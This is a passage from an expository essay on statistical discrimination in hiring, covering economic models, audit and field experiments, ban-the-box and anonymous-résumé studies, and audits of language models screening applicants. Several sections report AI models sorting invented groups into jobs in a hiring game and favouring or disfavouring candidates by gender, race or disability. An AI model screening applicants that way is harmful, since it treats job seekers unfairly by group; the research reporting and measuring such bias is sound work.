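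Galdin and Silbert's results sort workers by ability, not by group, so they don't show whether employers on the site started relying more on group averages. Employers there may have had little to gain from doing so, because the characteristics they could observe, such as a worker's reputation, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability.

The calculation also holds the averages fixed, and the worked example shows how that can mislead. Suppose AI help lets unqualified applicants get an unclear result 60% of the time, as often as qualified ones do. If employers accept unclear results, training is now worth only 0.4, so 25% train, and employers no longer benefit from accepting those results. The better outcome is no longer self-sustaining, though it would be if unqualified applicants got unclear results less than about 45% of the time. Both groups end up at 25%, and the gap closes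 because group A has fallen to group B's level. A less informative signal therefore makes an employer rely more on any existing group difference, but it can also remove that difference in a way no one would want.

### Outcomes the firm never sees

Employers who reject every unclear applicant from group B never find out how those people would have done. In the worked example they can still check their belief, because they know how accurate the test is. If 10% of the group pass, and 40% of qualified people pass, then 25% must be qualified. A firm can't make this check if it has to learn how accurate its test is from the people it hires.

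Suppose the firm knows nothing about two groups, both of which would average 60 on supervisors' ratings. It hires two people from group B, who happen to get 48 and 52, and a few from group A, who average about 60. If it then hires from the group with the better record, it will keep choosing group A. Group A's average will settle near 60, and group B's will stay at 50 because no new ratings come in. If the first two people from group B had averaged 70 instead, the firm would have hired more people from that group and the average would have come down to 60, so this way of hiring corrects overestimates but not underestimates.

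*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) shows when firms keep underrating a group. In its model, firms take turns hiring one worker each. They share all past records, predict skill by fitting a separate regression for each group, and choose the candidate with the highest prediction. The groups are in fact identical. If each opening attracts one candidate from each group, firms eventually correct the mistake. Sometimes the candidate from group A is weak enough that the firm hires the one from group B despite underrating them, and the new worker's record improves the estimate for group B.

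With many candidates from group A, at least one of them nearly always looks good. Komiyama and Noda proved that there is a chance firms never hire from group B again after an initial sampling period if each opening attracts one candidate from group B and more than log₂N from group A, where N is the number of openings. That chance shrinks very slowly, if at all, as N grows. For 1,000 openings, the condition means about ten candidates from group A for every one from group B. They call this imbalance small. It doesn't seem small, but their proof doesn't rule out that a smaller one would be enough.

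Whether the effects of early bad luck last also depends on whether employers learn from successes or failures. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which two workers have almost the same expected ability and the employer gives tasks to whoever looks better. If employers learn from conspicuous successes, the favoured worker looks worse the longer they go without one, until the employer gives the other worker a chance, so early discrimination corrects itself. If employers learn from conspicuous failures, the favoured worker looks steadily better as long as they don't fail, and a tiny initial difference grows into very different careers. Routine customer support seems closer to the failure case, because people notice mistakes more than good work.

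This matters for the customer-support firm, which found its predictions right on average in both groups. It could check them only for the people it hired, who were the applicants the model ranked highly. The firm could get the same result even if the model underrates everyone in group B who fell below the cutoff, and retraining on the new ratings wouldn't correct that error. To claim that the model has learned an *accurate* inference about group B, the firm needs outcomes for some people it would normally have rejected.

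*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu et al., 2018) studies this kind of feedback in lending. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. A rule that approves more people from a disadvantaged group can therefore raise the group's average score or, if too many of them default, lower it. Coate and Loury's quota can likewise help or harm, depending on the numbers.

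Language models that act as agents can form group preferences within a single conversation. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had models play a hiring game designed for human participants. Over 40 rounds, the player tries to make as many successful hires as possible for jobs such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. In each round, the player chooses among four applicants from invented groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and immediately learns whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know that.

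Wu and colleagues measured how concentrated each group was in particular types of job, on a scale from 0 (an even spread over the four types) to 2 (each group did only one type). Random assignment scores 0.25, because 40 hires never spread out perfectly. Human players scored 0.84, the leading models of the time averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. Newer and larger models generally sorted the groups more strongly than older and smaller ones. Which group got which job varied a lot from run to run, so the models were mostly not drawing on associations from their training data.

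The index records who got which job, which doesn't by itself show what a model believed about the groups. The game also gives a player little reason to try other combinations, since nine hires in ten succeed. When Wu and colleagues cut the success rate to 10%, the models tried more combinations and sorted the groups less, though most still sorted them more than chance would. Explicitly asking the models to value diversity reduced the sorting most reliably. Under the original instructions, making every Tufa a doctor and every Weki a janitor doesn't lower the expected number of successes, so a model that pursues only successes has no reason to stop doing it.

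## Are employers' beliefs about groups accurate?

In the models of Phelps and of Coate and Loury, employers' beliefs about groups are accurate. It is hard to tell whether real employers' beliefs are, because researchers can usually see whom an employer hires but not what the employer believes.

### One gap, several explanations

Suppose a hiring manager accepts applicants from group A who score at least 70 on the firm's test, but requires 80 from group B. She expects group A to average 60 and thinks that skill and test noise both have a variance of 100, so by Phelps's formula she estimates that a group A applicant who scores 70 has a skill of 65. The table lists four possible reasons why she requires 80 from group B. The last column gives the average score she would require if everyone took the test twice.

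| Her reason | Average skill she expects in group B | Test noise she expects in group B | Estimated skill she requires from group B | Average score she would require on two tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She thinks group B is less skilled | 50 | 100 | 65 | 72.5 |
| She thinks the test is less reliable for group B | 60 | 300 | 65 | 72.5 |
| She dislikes group B | 60 | 100 | 70 | 75 |
| She thinks group B is much less skilled, but wants to help it | 40 | 100 | 60 | 70 |

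Bohren and colleagues call the curve through such combinations an isodiscrimination curve. With the test noise fixed at 100, it is a straight line on which the skill she requires equals 40 plus half the average she expects.

Many researchers try to find the cause by comparing an employer's decisions with how the groups actually perform, which economists call an outcome test. If group B really averages 50 and the manager knows it, she must be in the top row and doesn't dislike the group. But the researcher has to assume that she knows it. If both groups actually average 60 and test scores are equally reliable for both, a researcher who makes the same assumption will conclude that the manager dislikes group B, when she may only have the average wrong. Outcome data can sometimes rule out accurate statistical discrimination, but they can't show whether the cause is dislike or a mistaken belief.

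The test can also make a mistaken employer look accurate. If group B averages 50, a manager who thinks it averages 40 but lowers her bar for its members to help them makes the same decisions as a manager who knows the true average and has no preference. Bohren and colleagues point out that such a manager might feel obliged to help only with entry-level jobs, and her low opinion of the group would then hold its members back when they are considered for promotion.

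Researchers can ask employers what they believe, or give them more results from the same kind of test. As the last column shows, a second test distinguishes the manager who dislikes group B from the two who have no preference, but it doesn't distinguish those two from each other or show whether either is right. Researchers can also tell employers the true averages and see whether they change their decisions.

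Of the 105 empirical papers that Bohren and colleagues reviewed, 49 formally tested whether the discrimination came from taste or statistical motives, but only seven tested whether beliefs were accurate. Some of the discrimination that older papers attributed to taste may therefore have come from inaccurate beliefs.

### An experiment that measured beliefs

Bohren and colleagues then ran an online hiring experiment. They had 589 people in the United States and India answer 50 maths questions, and recruited another 577 people to act as employers. Each employer saw the profiles of 20 workers, which listed country, gender, age and trivia such as favourite colour, but no test results. Employers stated the most they would pay to hire each worker, and earned one cent for each correct answer by a worker they hired. The employers then estimated each group's average score, learned the true averages,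 and made offers to ten more workers.

| | Indian workers compared with American workers | Men compared with women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in average offer, in cents | +2.14 | +1.05 |
| Difference in scores that employers expected | +2.72 | +1.89 |
| Actual difference in scores | −0.65 | +3.32 |
| Change in the offer gap after employers saw the true averages | −1.07 | +0.64 |

Employers offered Indian workers 2.14 cents more, although American workers had scored slightly higher. A later draft by Bohren and colleagues shows that the difference in scores could easily be due to chance. Employers expected Indian workers to score 2.72 points higher, which more than accounts for the higher offers. After adjusting for that belief, the offers suggest, if anything, a slight preference against Indian workers. Under an outcome test, the higher offers would instead look like a preference for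 Indian workers or against Americans.

Employers made the opposite error about gender. They expected men to do better than women but underestimated the gap in scores. Because the gap in offers was smaller than the gap in scores, an outcome test would indicate a taste against men. Most of that apparent taste disappears once the researcher accounts for what employers believed.

When employers saw the true averages, the premium for Indian workers fell by half and the gap between men and women widened, though the evidence for the widening is weaker. Correcting a belief therefore reduces discrimination only if the employer had exaggerated the difference. It isn't clear why half of the premium remained, because the researchers didn't ask about beliefs a second time. Employers may not have fully accepted the new figures, or they may have had some other reason for their offers. Only a few cents were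 at stake, and the employers weren't professional recruiters. The experiment shows that people can discriminate because of an honest mistake, but it doesn't show how often recruiters make one.

### Evidence from wages

In 2001 Joseph Altonji and Charles Pierret published a test for statistical discrimination that uses ordinary wage data. Employers know little about new workers and learn more as they watch them work. If employers start from group averages, group membership should matter less for pay as workers gain experience, and ability that employers couldn't see at first should matter more. Checking this requires a measure of ability that employers don't have, so Altonji and Pierret used scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which a long-running US survey had given to its young participants.

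If employers use group membership, the pay gap between equally skilled workers from different groups should shrink with time on the job, while the gap in the groups' average pay stays the same. If employers ignore group membership, the gap in average pay should grow. Using Phelps's numbers, suppose average skill is 60 in group A and 50 in group B, and time on the job gives employers the equivalent of further test results. Employers who use group membership give two equally skilled workers from different groups estimates that differ by 5 points after one test, 2 after four and 1 after nine, and the groups' average pay differs by 10 throughout. If employers ignore group membership, the gap in average pay grows from 5.6 after one test to 8.3 after four and 9.2 after nine, as they learn more about each worker's skill.

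For education, Altonji and Pierret found the pattern they expected from statistical discrimination. As workers gained experience, schooling mattered less for their pay, and test scores that employers couldn't see mattered more. They didn't find the expected pattern for race, where the pay gap between Black and white workers was small at first and widened with experience. Part of the widening disappeared once they allowed the effect of test scores to grow with experience. They concluded that there was little evidence of statistical discrimination by race in wages.

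This evidence concerns whether employers used race to set pay, not whether their beliefs were accurate, since an exaggerated belief would also fade as employers learned. The widening could also come from discrimination in training or promotion. And wage data cover only people who have jobs, so an employer who never hires from a group doesn't appear to underpay it.

### How much employers differ

Evidence on hiring looks quite different. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sent more than 83,000 invented applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. "Systemic" in the title means that a pattern runs through a whole company. They measured what Bohren, Hull and Imas call direct discrimination, because they assigned the applicants' names at random.

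Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, about 9% of the contact rate for Black applicants. The Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024) reports that this gap is much smaller than in Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 study, where white names received 50% more callbacks. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large employers may be less biased, and that the high overall contact rate may also make the proportional gap smaller.

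Companies varied widely around this average. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, of which no more than 5% were expected to be false positives. Men and women did equally well on average because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

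If judging applicants by group were simply an efficient response to facts about them, companies hiring for similar jobs should respond similarly to the same résumés. Their responses varied, though some of the variation could have a business reason. Industry accounts for about half of the variation between companies. The gaps between groups were larger in sectors where staff deal with people, so some employers may have been catering to customers' prejudices, which can be profitable but isn't an inference about how well an applicant would work.

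The racial gap was also smaller at more profitable companies, which fits Becker's argument that prejudiced employers lose profit by turning away good workers. An employer who turns them away because of a false belief loses the same profit. The correlation doesn't show that discrimination lowered profits, and Kline and colleagues measured neither beliefs nor productivity, so they can't tell how much of the gap came from false beliefs. But gaps were much smaller at companies that recruited centrally, which suggests that the gaps depend partly on how a company hires and not just on who applies.

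Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) found that discrimination also depends on the type of work. They sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 job advertisements for new graduates. In management occupations, Black men, Black women, white women and Hispanic men received 28 to 43 percent fewer callbacks than otherwise identical white men. Their explanation is that employers discriminate more when they rely on subjective judgement instead of things they can verify. This doesn't show why employers discriminate, because an employer who can verify little has more reason to rely on group averages, as in Phelps's formula, but can also more easily act on dislike without anyone noticing.

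### Accurate beliefs about differences that discrimination created

An employer can be right about a group and still rely on a difference that other employers created. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) used their iterated audit to measure this in two field experiments.

The October 2024 draft describes the first of these in detail. The researchers applied to companies in the car industry, where Kline and colleagues had found the largest racial gaps. Among applicants with no work experience, 25.6% of those with distinctively white names received a callback, compared with 13.2% of those with distinctively Black names. Among applicants with one previous job, the rates were 31% and 27%. An ordinary correspondence experiment with experienced applicants would find a gap of only 4 points, because it would leave out the people who never got that previous job.

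To work out who gets the experience, the researchers counted local openings and surveyed 107 hiring managers about how often callbacks lead to offers. On average, the managers estimated that 55% of callbacks to applicants without experience lead to offers. If each applicant tries eight openings, the median number in the local markets studied, and the results are independent, 70% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants get at least one offer. With one opening, the chances are 14% and 7%, and with 40, nearly everyone in both groups gets an offer. Earlier discrimination therefore creates the largest difference in experience when jobs are neither very scarce nor very plentiful.

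Bohren, Hull and Imas estimate that, at the median number of openings, total discrimination in the second round of hiring is nearly double direct discrimination. Roughly half of the total is therefore systemic and would remain if employers applied the same rule to everyone.

The split depends on whether the researcher applies to everyone the rule employers used for Black applicants or the one they used for white applicants. A previous job raised the callback rate by about 14 points for Black applicants but only 5 for white applicants, so the difference in experience counts for more under the first rule. The estimate also relies on about a thousand applications to companies that the researchers chose for their large gaps, and on managers' own reports of how often they make offers, so it wouldn't be safe to apply the figure of one half to other industries.

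The other field experiment was about recommendation letters for jobs in science and technology. Real letters describe people who differ in more than gender, so the researchers had a language model write letters from identical résumés under male and female names. One letter for a man said he "independently spearheaded projects", while one for a woman said she "reliably developed and maintained software applications". Then 296 hiring managers rated candidates and estimated their wages.

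Women with the letters the model wrote for women scored 0.29 standard deviations lower on likelihood of hiring, and 0.31 lower on expected wage, than men with the letters it wrote for men. When women had the men's letters, with only the name and pronouns changed, the differences from men were small and could have been chance. So essentially all of the disparity came through the letters. Earlier studies found similar differences in the language of letters written by people, but the results for the model's letters don't show how much human-written letters affect hiring.

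Employers who know about such a bias could correct for it. Bohren, Hull and Imas tested whether people do so in a laboratory experiment in their December 2023 draft. The researchers randomly assigned workers to two groups and gave "recommenders" a measure of each worker's performance, inflated for one group and deflated for the other. "Evaluators" saw only the recommenders' predictions. Both recommenders and evaluators knew about the distortion and earned more for accurate predictions. Although they had the information needed to form accurate beliefs, the recommenders corrected only part of the distortion, and the evaluators made no statistically significant correction for the rest.

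### Past decisions and past outcomes as training data

A model trained on a firm's past hiring decisions learns to imitate the firm's recruiters, including their dislikes and mistakes. In the online experiment, a model trained on employers' offers would predict offers 2.14 cents higher for Indian workers than for American workers, although the two groups did about equally well on the questions. The same model would predict offers 1.05 cents higher for men than for women, while a model trained on the actual scores would predict scores 3.32 points higher for men. Training on measured outcomes instead of past decisions would make the model more accurate about both comparisons, but it would narrow the gap between Indian and American workers and widen the gap between men and women.

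Outcome records, like supervisors' ratings, can be biased. Bohren and colleagues cite research finding that police officers were more likely to understate the recorded speed for white drivers than for minority drivers. A model trained on those records would learn a difference in speeding that is partly due to the officers' leniency.

Training a model on accurate outcomes can sometimes undo earlier discrimination. Suppose two groups of equal size both average 60 in skill, with a variance of 100, but previous employers' references rate people from group B 10 points too low. The references also contain random noise with a variance of 100. A model trained on group membership and accurate performance ratings will learn to correct for the bias. For a reference of 60, it will predict 60 for someone from group A and 65 for someone from group B, so statistical discrimination here favours the group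 that suffered the earlier discrimination. If the firm deletes the group label, the model will predict 62.2 for both and will underrate group B by 2.2 points on average.

Accurate outcomes don't help in this way when earlier discrimination changed performance itself. Bohren and colleagues mention minority baseball pitchers who expect umpires to be biased and so pitch differently, which lowers their measured performance. Bohren, Hull and Imas created a similar situation in another laboratory experiment from their 2023 draft. Two companies paid participants according to a noisy measure of their effort, and one paid members of one group less for the same effort. Participants who expected this worked less hard, so they also earned less from the company that treated everyone alike. A model trained on data from the company that treated everyone alike would correctly predict less effort from the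 group, but the company's own records wouldn't show why.

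## What happens when employers get less or more information about individuals?

Phelps's formula implies that the less an employer knows about each applicant, the more it should rely on group averages. Researchers have checked this by studying employers who stopped seeing criminal records or names, and employers who started using drug tests or personality tests.

### Hiding criminal records

Many American job applications include a box for applicants to tick if they have a criminal conviction. By 2016, 23 states and more than 100 cities and counties had adopted "ban the box" rules, which make employers wait until later in the hiring process to ask about convictions. Supporters hoped the rules would help Black men in particular, who are more likely to have records. But an employer who can't see applicants' records may use an applicant's race to guess whether they have one.

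Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested whether this happens by sending about 15,000 applications to private employers in New Jersey and New York City, some before the rules took effect there in 2015 and some after. The jobs were entry-level, mostly in chain shops and restaurants. The invented applicants were all young men, half with distinctively Black names and half with distinctively white ones. Half had a conviction for a minor, nonviolent felony. Most of the employers had never asked about records, so they served as a comparison group for changes unrelated to the rules.

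Before the rules took effect, employers with the box called white applicants back 7% more often than comparable Black applicants. After those employers removed the box, they called white applicants back 43% more often. Agan and Starr's earlier draft, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), put the second figure at 45% and reported how callbacks changed at the affected employers for people with and without records. Callbacks also rose by 1.3 percentage points at the unaffected employers, so the last column subtracts that increase.

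| Applicant | Callbacks before | Callbacks after | Change beyond the general rise, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black, no record | 12.7% | 11% | −3.0 |
| Black, with a record | 8.4% | 11% | +1.3 |
| White, no record | 13.8% | 15% | −0.1 |
| White, with a record | 8.8% | 15% | +4.9 |

White men with records gained most, and Black men without records lost. Adjusted for the general rise in callbacks, the callback rate for white applicants was almost exactly what it had been for white applicants without records. If callbacks fall in proportion to the suspected chance of a record, the table implies that employers assumed about 2% of white applicants and 70% of Black applicants had records.

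The real difference is much smaller. In survey data that Agan and Starr analysed, 29.4% of young Black men without a college degree had a conviction, compared with 24.7% of young white men without one. But a manager who calls only the best few applicants can turn a small difference in the estimated chance of a conviction into a large difference in callbacks, so the 70% shouldn't be taken literally.

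Employers' response to the GED, a certificate for people who didn't finish high school, is better evidence of a mistake. Agan and Starr also varied whether applicants had a GED or an ordinary diploma. In the survey, 43% of young men with a GED had a conviction by age 25, compared with 18% of those with a diploma. The GED is therefore a far stronger predictor of a conviction than race, yet employers almost ignored it, with or without the box. Agan and Starr conclude that employers exaggerated the racial difference in conviction rates.

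Dislike of Black applicants could explain some of the change, but not why Black men without records lost callbacks. Suppose an employer always rejects Black applicants and also rejects anyone with a criminal record. Once the form stops asking about records, that employer will call more white applicants with records but still no Black applicants.

### Did fewer Black men get jobs?

A callback may not lead to a job, and an applicant passed over by one chain may find work at another, so callback rates don't measure the effect on employment. Doleac and Hansen studied that effect in *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?* by comparing places that adopted ban-the-box rules at different times. They found that the rules lowered the chance of having a job by 3.4 percentage points for young, low-skilled Black men and by 2.3 points for young, low-skilled Hispanic men.

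Shoag and Veuger (2021), in *Ban-the-Box Measures Help High-Crime Neighborhoods*, found instead that the measures raised employment among residents of high-crime neighbourhoods by up to 4%, with the largest increases in public-sector and low-wage jobs. In a 2016 draft, *Banning the Box*, they reported that Black men gained on the whole, while women, especially Black women, lost. Employers also started asking for more experience and education.

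In the same draft, Shoag and Veuger dispute what the callback experiment implies for Black men as a group. Half of the invented applicants had records, so the overall effect depends on how common records are among real applicants. Using the survey's conviction rates, Agan and Starr calculated that callbacks would fall by 1.7 points for Black men and rise by 1.1 for white men. Shoag and Veuger instead used arrest rates by age 23, which were 49% for Black men and 38% for white men, and found that callbacks for Black men would barely change, from 9.9% to 9.8%. Agan and Starr's calculation seems closer to the real effect on callbacks, because the application forms mostly asked about convictions and many arrests don't lead to one.

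Later work has weakened the case that the rules reduced employment. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen had recorded the laws. The result stayed about the same in the Current Population Survey. But they found no statistically significant effect in the American Community Survey, which is much larger and so better able to detect an effect of that size. The two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, and Burton and Wasser couldn't account for the difference by who was in each sample or how the surveys weighted them.

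Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, roughly reproduced the fall in young Black men's employment for 2004–2014, but found no significant effect for 2004–2019. The fall in the 2004–2014 data came mainly from laws that covered only state government jobs. Those laws appeared to cut young Black men's employment by 10 percentage points, although only about 2% of the sample worked in such jobs. The effect also disappeared in places with many state workers. Kaestner and Wang think the 2004–2014 result was probably spurious. They are also sceptical of Shoag and Veuger's 4% estimate, because few people in high-crime neighbourhoods have records.

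Kaestner and Wang count seven employment studies, including their own, of which two found benefits, three found no effect and two found harm. They warn that small samples and imprecise data on who is covered make real effects hard to detect. Most of the laws in the earlier studies also applied only to public employers, while Agan and Starr studied private ones. So there is good evidence that some private employers relied more on race when they couldn't see records, but it is unclear whether this reduced employment among Black men.

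### Hiding names

If employers guess from race, they could also be prevented from seeing it, and Agan and Starr suggest that employers could try removing names and addresses. The French public employment service had already tried something similar. In *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) studied firms that volunteered for a trial and then received either ordinary or anonymous résumés at random. According to *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, the anonymous résumés left out the name, gender, age, address and marital status. "Minority" candidates were those born abroad or to immigrant parents, or living in deprived neighbourhoods.

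The firms interviewed other candidates at a rate 2.4 percentage points higher than minority candidates when résumés were ordinary, and 13 points higher when they were anonymous. The gap in hiring also widened by 3.7 points.

The result is partly explained by which firms volunteered. J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* reports that the participating firms were more likely to interview and hire minority candidates when names were visible than the firms that declined. There was therefore little discrimination at the participating firms for anonymity to prevent. A compulsory rule would also cover the firms that declined, and might affect them differently.

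The participating firms also paid less attention to interrupted work histories when the candidate was from a minority, and they couldn't make this allowance without names. Suppose an employer deducts 10 points for a year out of work from majority candidates but only 4 from minority candidates, because she thinks minority candidates often struggle to find work through no fault of their own. If 80% of the candidates with such a gap are from the majority, her best single deduction for an anonymous résumé is 8.8 points. A minority candidate with a gap then loses another 4.8 points, and a majority candidate gains 1.2. She now treats both groups the same, but she misjudges the minority candidates more.

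### Adding a drug test

Between 1988 and 1993, the share of US workplaces with at least 50 employees that tested for drugs rose from 16% to 48%. Many people assumed this would hurt Black workers. *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment* (Wozniak, 2014) examined that assumption by comparing states that passed laws encouraging testing with states that restricted it or did neither.

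The laws encouraging testing raised the share of low-skilled Black men working in industries where testing was common by 7–10% compared with all states without such laws, and by as much as 30% compared with states that restricted testing. Their wages also rose, by 3–4% on the first comparison and 12% on the second, mainly because more of them moved to large firms and better-paying industries.

Black and white Americans reported using drugs at almost the same rate. Among people without any college education, 19% of each group had used drugs in the past month. But other research suggests that the public and the police thought drug use was much more common among Black people. A drug test would help Black applicants most if employers shared that belief.

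Suppose an employer thinks that 30% of Black applicants and 15% of white applicants use drugs, and starts using a test that catches 80% of users and never fails a non-user. By Bayes' rule, the employer should then think that 7.9% of Black applicants who pass are users, compared with 3.4% of white applicants who pass. The employer's belief about the groups is as wrong as before, but the estimated gap between Black and white applicants shrinks from 15 percentage points to 4.5 among those who pass.

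Wozniak couldn't tell whether the test helped by correcting a false belief or by giving employers more information about Black applicants than other sources had. The second explanation requires only that employers had less reliable evidence about one group, as in the second textbook case, not that they were wrong about averages. She also couldn't observe which employers tested. Evidence is mixed on whether laws restricting testing reduced it, which makes the comparison behind the 30% figure harder to interpret.

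### Adding a test on which minorities score lower

The two groups should have passed a drug test at similar rates. The effect of a test is harder to predict when one group does worse on it. *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2004) studied a retailer whose 1,363 stores had hired using a paper form and an interview. Over the year starting in June 1999, the stores added a computer-scored, 100-item personality test that measured traits such as conscientiousness. Managers still made the decisions, but the company strongly discouraged them from hiring anyone in the lowest quarter of scores, and fewer than 1% of hires came from that quarter.

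Because stores adopted the test at different times, Autor and Scarborough could compare stores with and without it over the same months. Employees hired with the test stayed 10–12% longer, and the researchers used length of stay as their measure of productivity. Minority applicants scored significantly lower than white applicants, yet testing had "no measurable impact on minority hiring", and length of stay rose about as much for minority employees as for white ones.

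Autor and Scarborough explain this by separating two effects of a test. It makes managers' estimates of individuals more precise, and it may change what managers believe about a group. A group's low average scores reduce its hiring only if they are lower than managers already expected.

In the earlier example, average skill is 60 in group A and 50 in group B, both with a variance of 100. Suppose managers hire anyone whose skill they estimate at above 60. At first they use only an interview, which has a noise variance of 300. They then add a test with a noise variance of 150, which reduces the combined noise variance to 100, and they also learn the true group averages from the results. They already knew group A's average, so they hire half of group A both before and after adding the test.

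| Average skill managers first expect in group B | Share of group B hired before the test | Share hired after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 (too high) | 31% | 7.9% |
| 50 (correct) | 2.3% | 7.9% |
| 40 (too low) | 0.02% | 7.9% |

Group B's test scores are the same in every row. The test hurts the group only if managers had overrated the group. If they were right about its average, the test helps by letting more strong individuals from group B stand out. Autor and Scarborough expect this benefit to be small in practice. The benefit is large in this example because managers are much more selective with group B and can hire everyone who clears the bar instead of filling a fixed number of jobs.

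The result at the retailer suggests that managers already expected about as large a difference between the groups as the test showed. Unchanged hiring doesn't by itself prove that they were right, because the interview and the test could have been biased to the same extent. Autor and Scarborough compared the actual scores, hiring and length of employment with a simulation, and concluded that, most plausibly, neither was biased. But Agan and Starr take the study to mean that the stores were statistically discriminating before they had the test.

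### The same choices for a model

A firm that applied a ban-the-box rule to a model would delete the column for criminal records. Suppose that a record lowers expected performance by 10 points, and that race makes no difference among people with the same record. An accurate model that has the column would then ignore race. Once the column is gone, the best prediction depends on each applicant's chance of having a record. At the survey's conviction rates, the model would subtract 2.9 points from Black applicants and 2.5 from white ones. Deleting the column therefore makes race useful for prediction, because the model can use it to infer who is likely to have a record.

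The racial gap is only about half a point because the true difference in conviction rates is small. If the model used the GED instead, the gap between applicants with a GED and those with a diploma would be 2.5 points, so a model trained on accurate outcomes would use the GED far more than race. The employers in the experiment did the reverse, and a model trained to imitate their callbacks would learn to do the same.

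Deleting race as well would remove the racial gap only if the remaining columns didn't reveal race. It could also make the model's predictions from those columns less accurate, as the French firms became worse at interpreting gaps in work histories.

Adding evidence works differently. In the first textbook case, the firm can delete the group label, give everyone more tests of the same quality, or do both. The last column compares two applicants, one from each group, with the same average score.

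| Information the model has | Mean squared error | Gap between their predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One test and the group label | 50 | 5 points |
| One test, no label | 55.6 | none |
| Nine tests and the group label | 10 | 1 point |
| Nine tests, no label | 10.2 | none |

With nine tests, the model is more accurate and relies less on group membership. The firm can then delete the label while losing almost no accuracy, although it has to pay for the tests. But better evidence doesn't make the groups' hiring rates equal. Even if the firm could measure skill perfectly and hired everyone above 60, it would hire half of group A and 16% of group B.

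The studies of employers are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. People made the hiring decisions in all of them, and a manager can ignore a strong clue, such as the GED, that a model trained on enough outcomes would use. The American studies also concern mostly low-skilled or entry-level work and particular laws or companies. A firm that hires engineers may already know much more about each applicant, so one more test would change its hiring decisions less.

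Extra information can also mislead employers about one group. Shoag and Veuger describe a case in which the justice system treats one group more harshly, so its members' records make them look like worse workers than they are, and employers don't realise this. Interviewing applicants before seeing their records can help that group, provided the interview is a good enough guide to how well they would work.

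New information can create a hiring gap between groups even if it is accurate on average for both. Suppose groups A and B both average 60, and the firm hires everyone with an estimate above 65 using the interview alone. It hires 16% of each group. The firm then adds a test that works as before for group A but reveals nothing about group B. It now hires 24% of group A and still 16% of group B. If the number of jobs is fixed, group B loses jobs because the firm has learned more about group A. With groups of the same size, the firm has to raise its cutoff to about 66, and it then hires 20% of group A and 12% of group B.

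## Do language models learn accurate group inferences?

The customer-support firm trained its model on its own records, so minimising prediction error pushed the estimates towards the actual average for each group and score. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many organisations instead give résumés to a general-purpose language model without adapting it to the task. To make such a model, developers first train a *base model* to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and its developer's norms, including norms against discrimination. Neither stage directly rewards accurate estimates of how well people do a job. A model can predict text about workers well but estimate their performance poorly, so researchers have to test whether its inferences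 about groups are accurate.

### Which applicants the models favour

Most researchers have audited language models the way economists audit employers, by changing the name on a résumé. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports such an audit of 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced applicants with white names 2.1 percentage points more often, about the same gap that Kline and colleagues found at large US employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 percentage points, although two of those results could be chance given the number of models tested. The other four,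 including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear gap.

In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested language models on real applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district, altered to suggest different races and genders. The models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. The researchers guessed that post-training was responsible, but their experiment couldn't confirm it.

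Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested that explanation by comparing base models with their post-trained versions. They generated résumés for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment, and added a statement of each candidate's gender, race and disability status. Each of 29 models made 70,800 choices between two candidates who differed in both qualifications and group. The researchers had a number for every qualification, so they could estimate how much weight each model put on, for example, a year of education or being a woman.

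The 20 post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability. These effects are modest, since a 13% difference means that a model choosing between a man and a woman with the same qualifications picks the woman about 53% of the time. In the correspondence experiments that Wang, Shen and Thaler use for comparison, human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses, disabled applicants 41% fewer, and women 4% more.

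The researchers could also test the base versions of ten of the post-trained models. The first two columns of numbers below show how belonging to a group changed a candidate's odds of selection. The last two show how many years of education would have changed the odds by the same amount.

| Candidate | Odds, base models | Odds, post-trained models | Years of education, base | Years of education, post-trained |
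| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman, compared with a man | +2.6% | +13.5% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Black, compared with white | +1.9% | +10.1% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Disabled, compared with not disabled | −3.4% | −8.3% | 1.6 | 0.9 |

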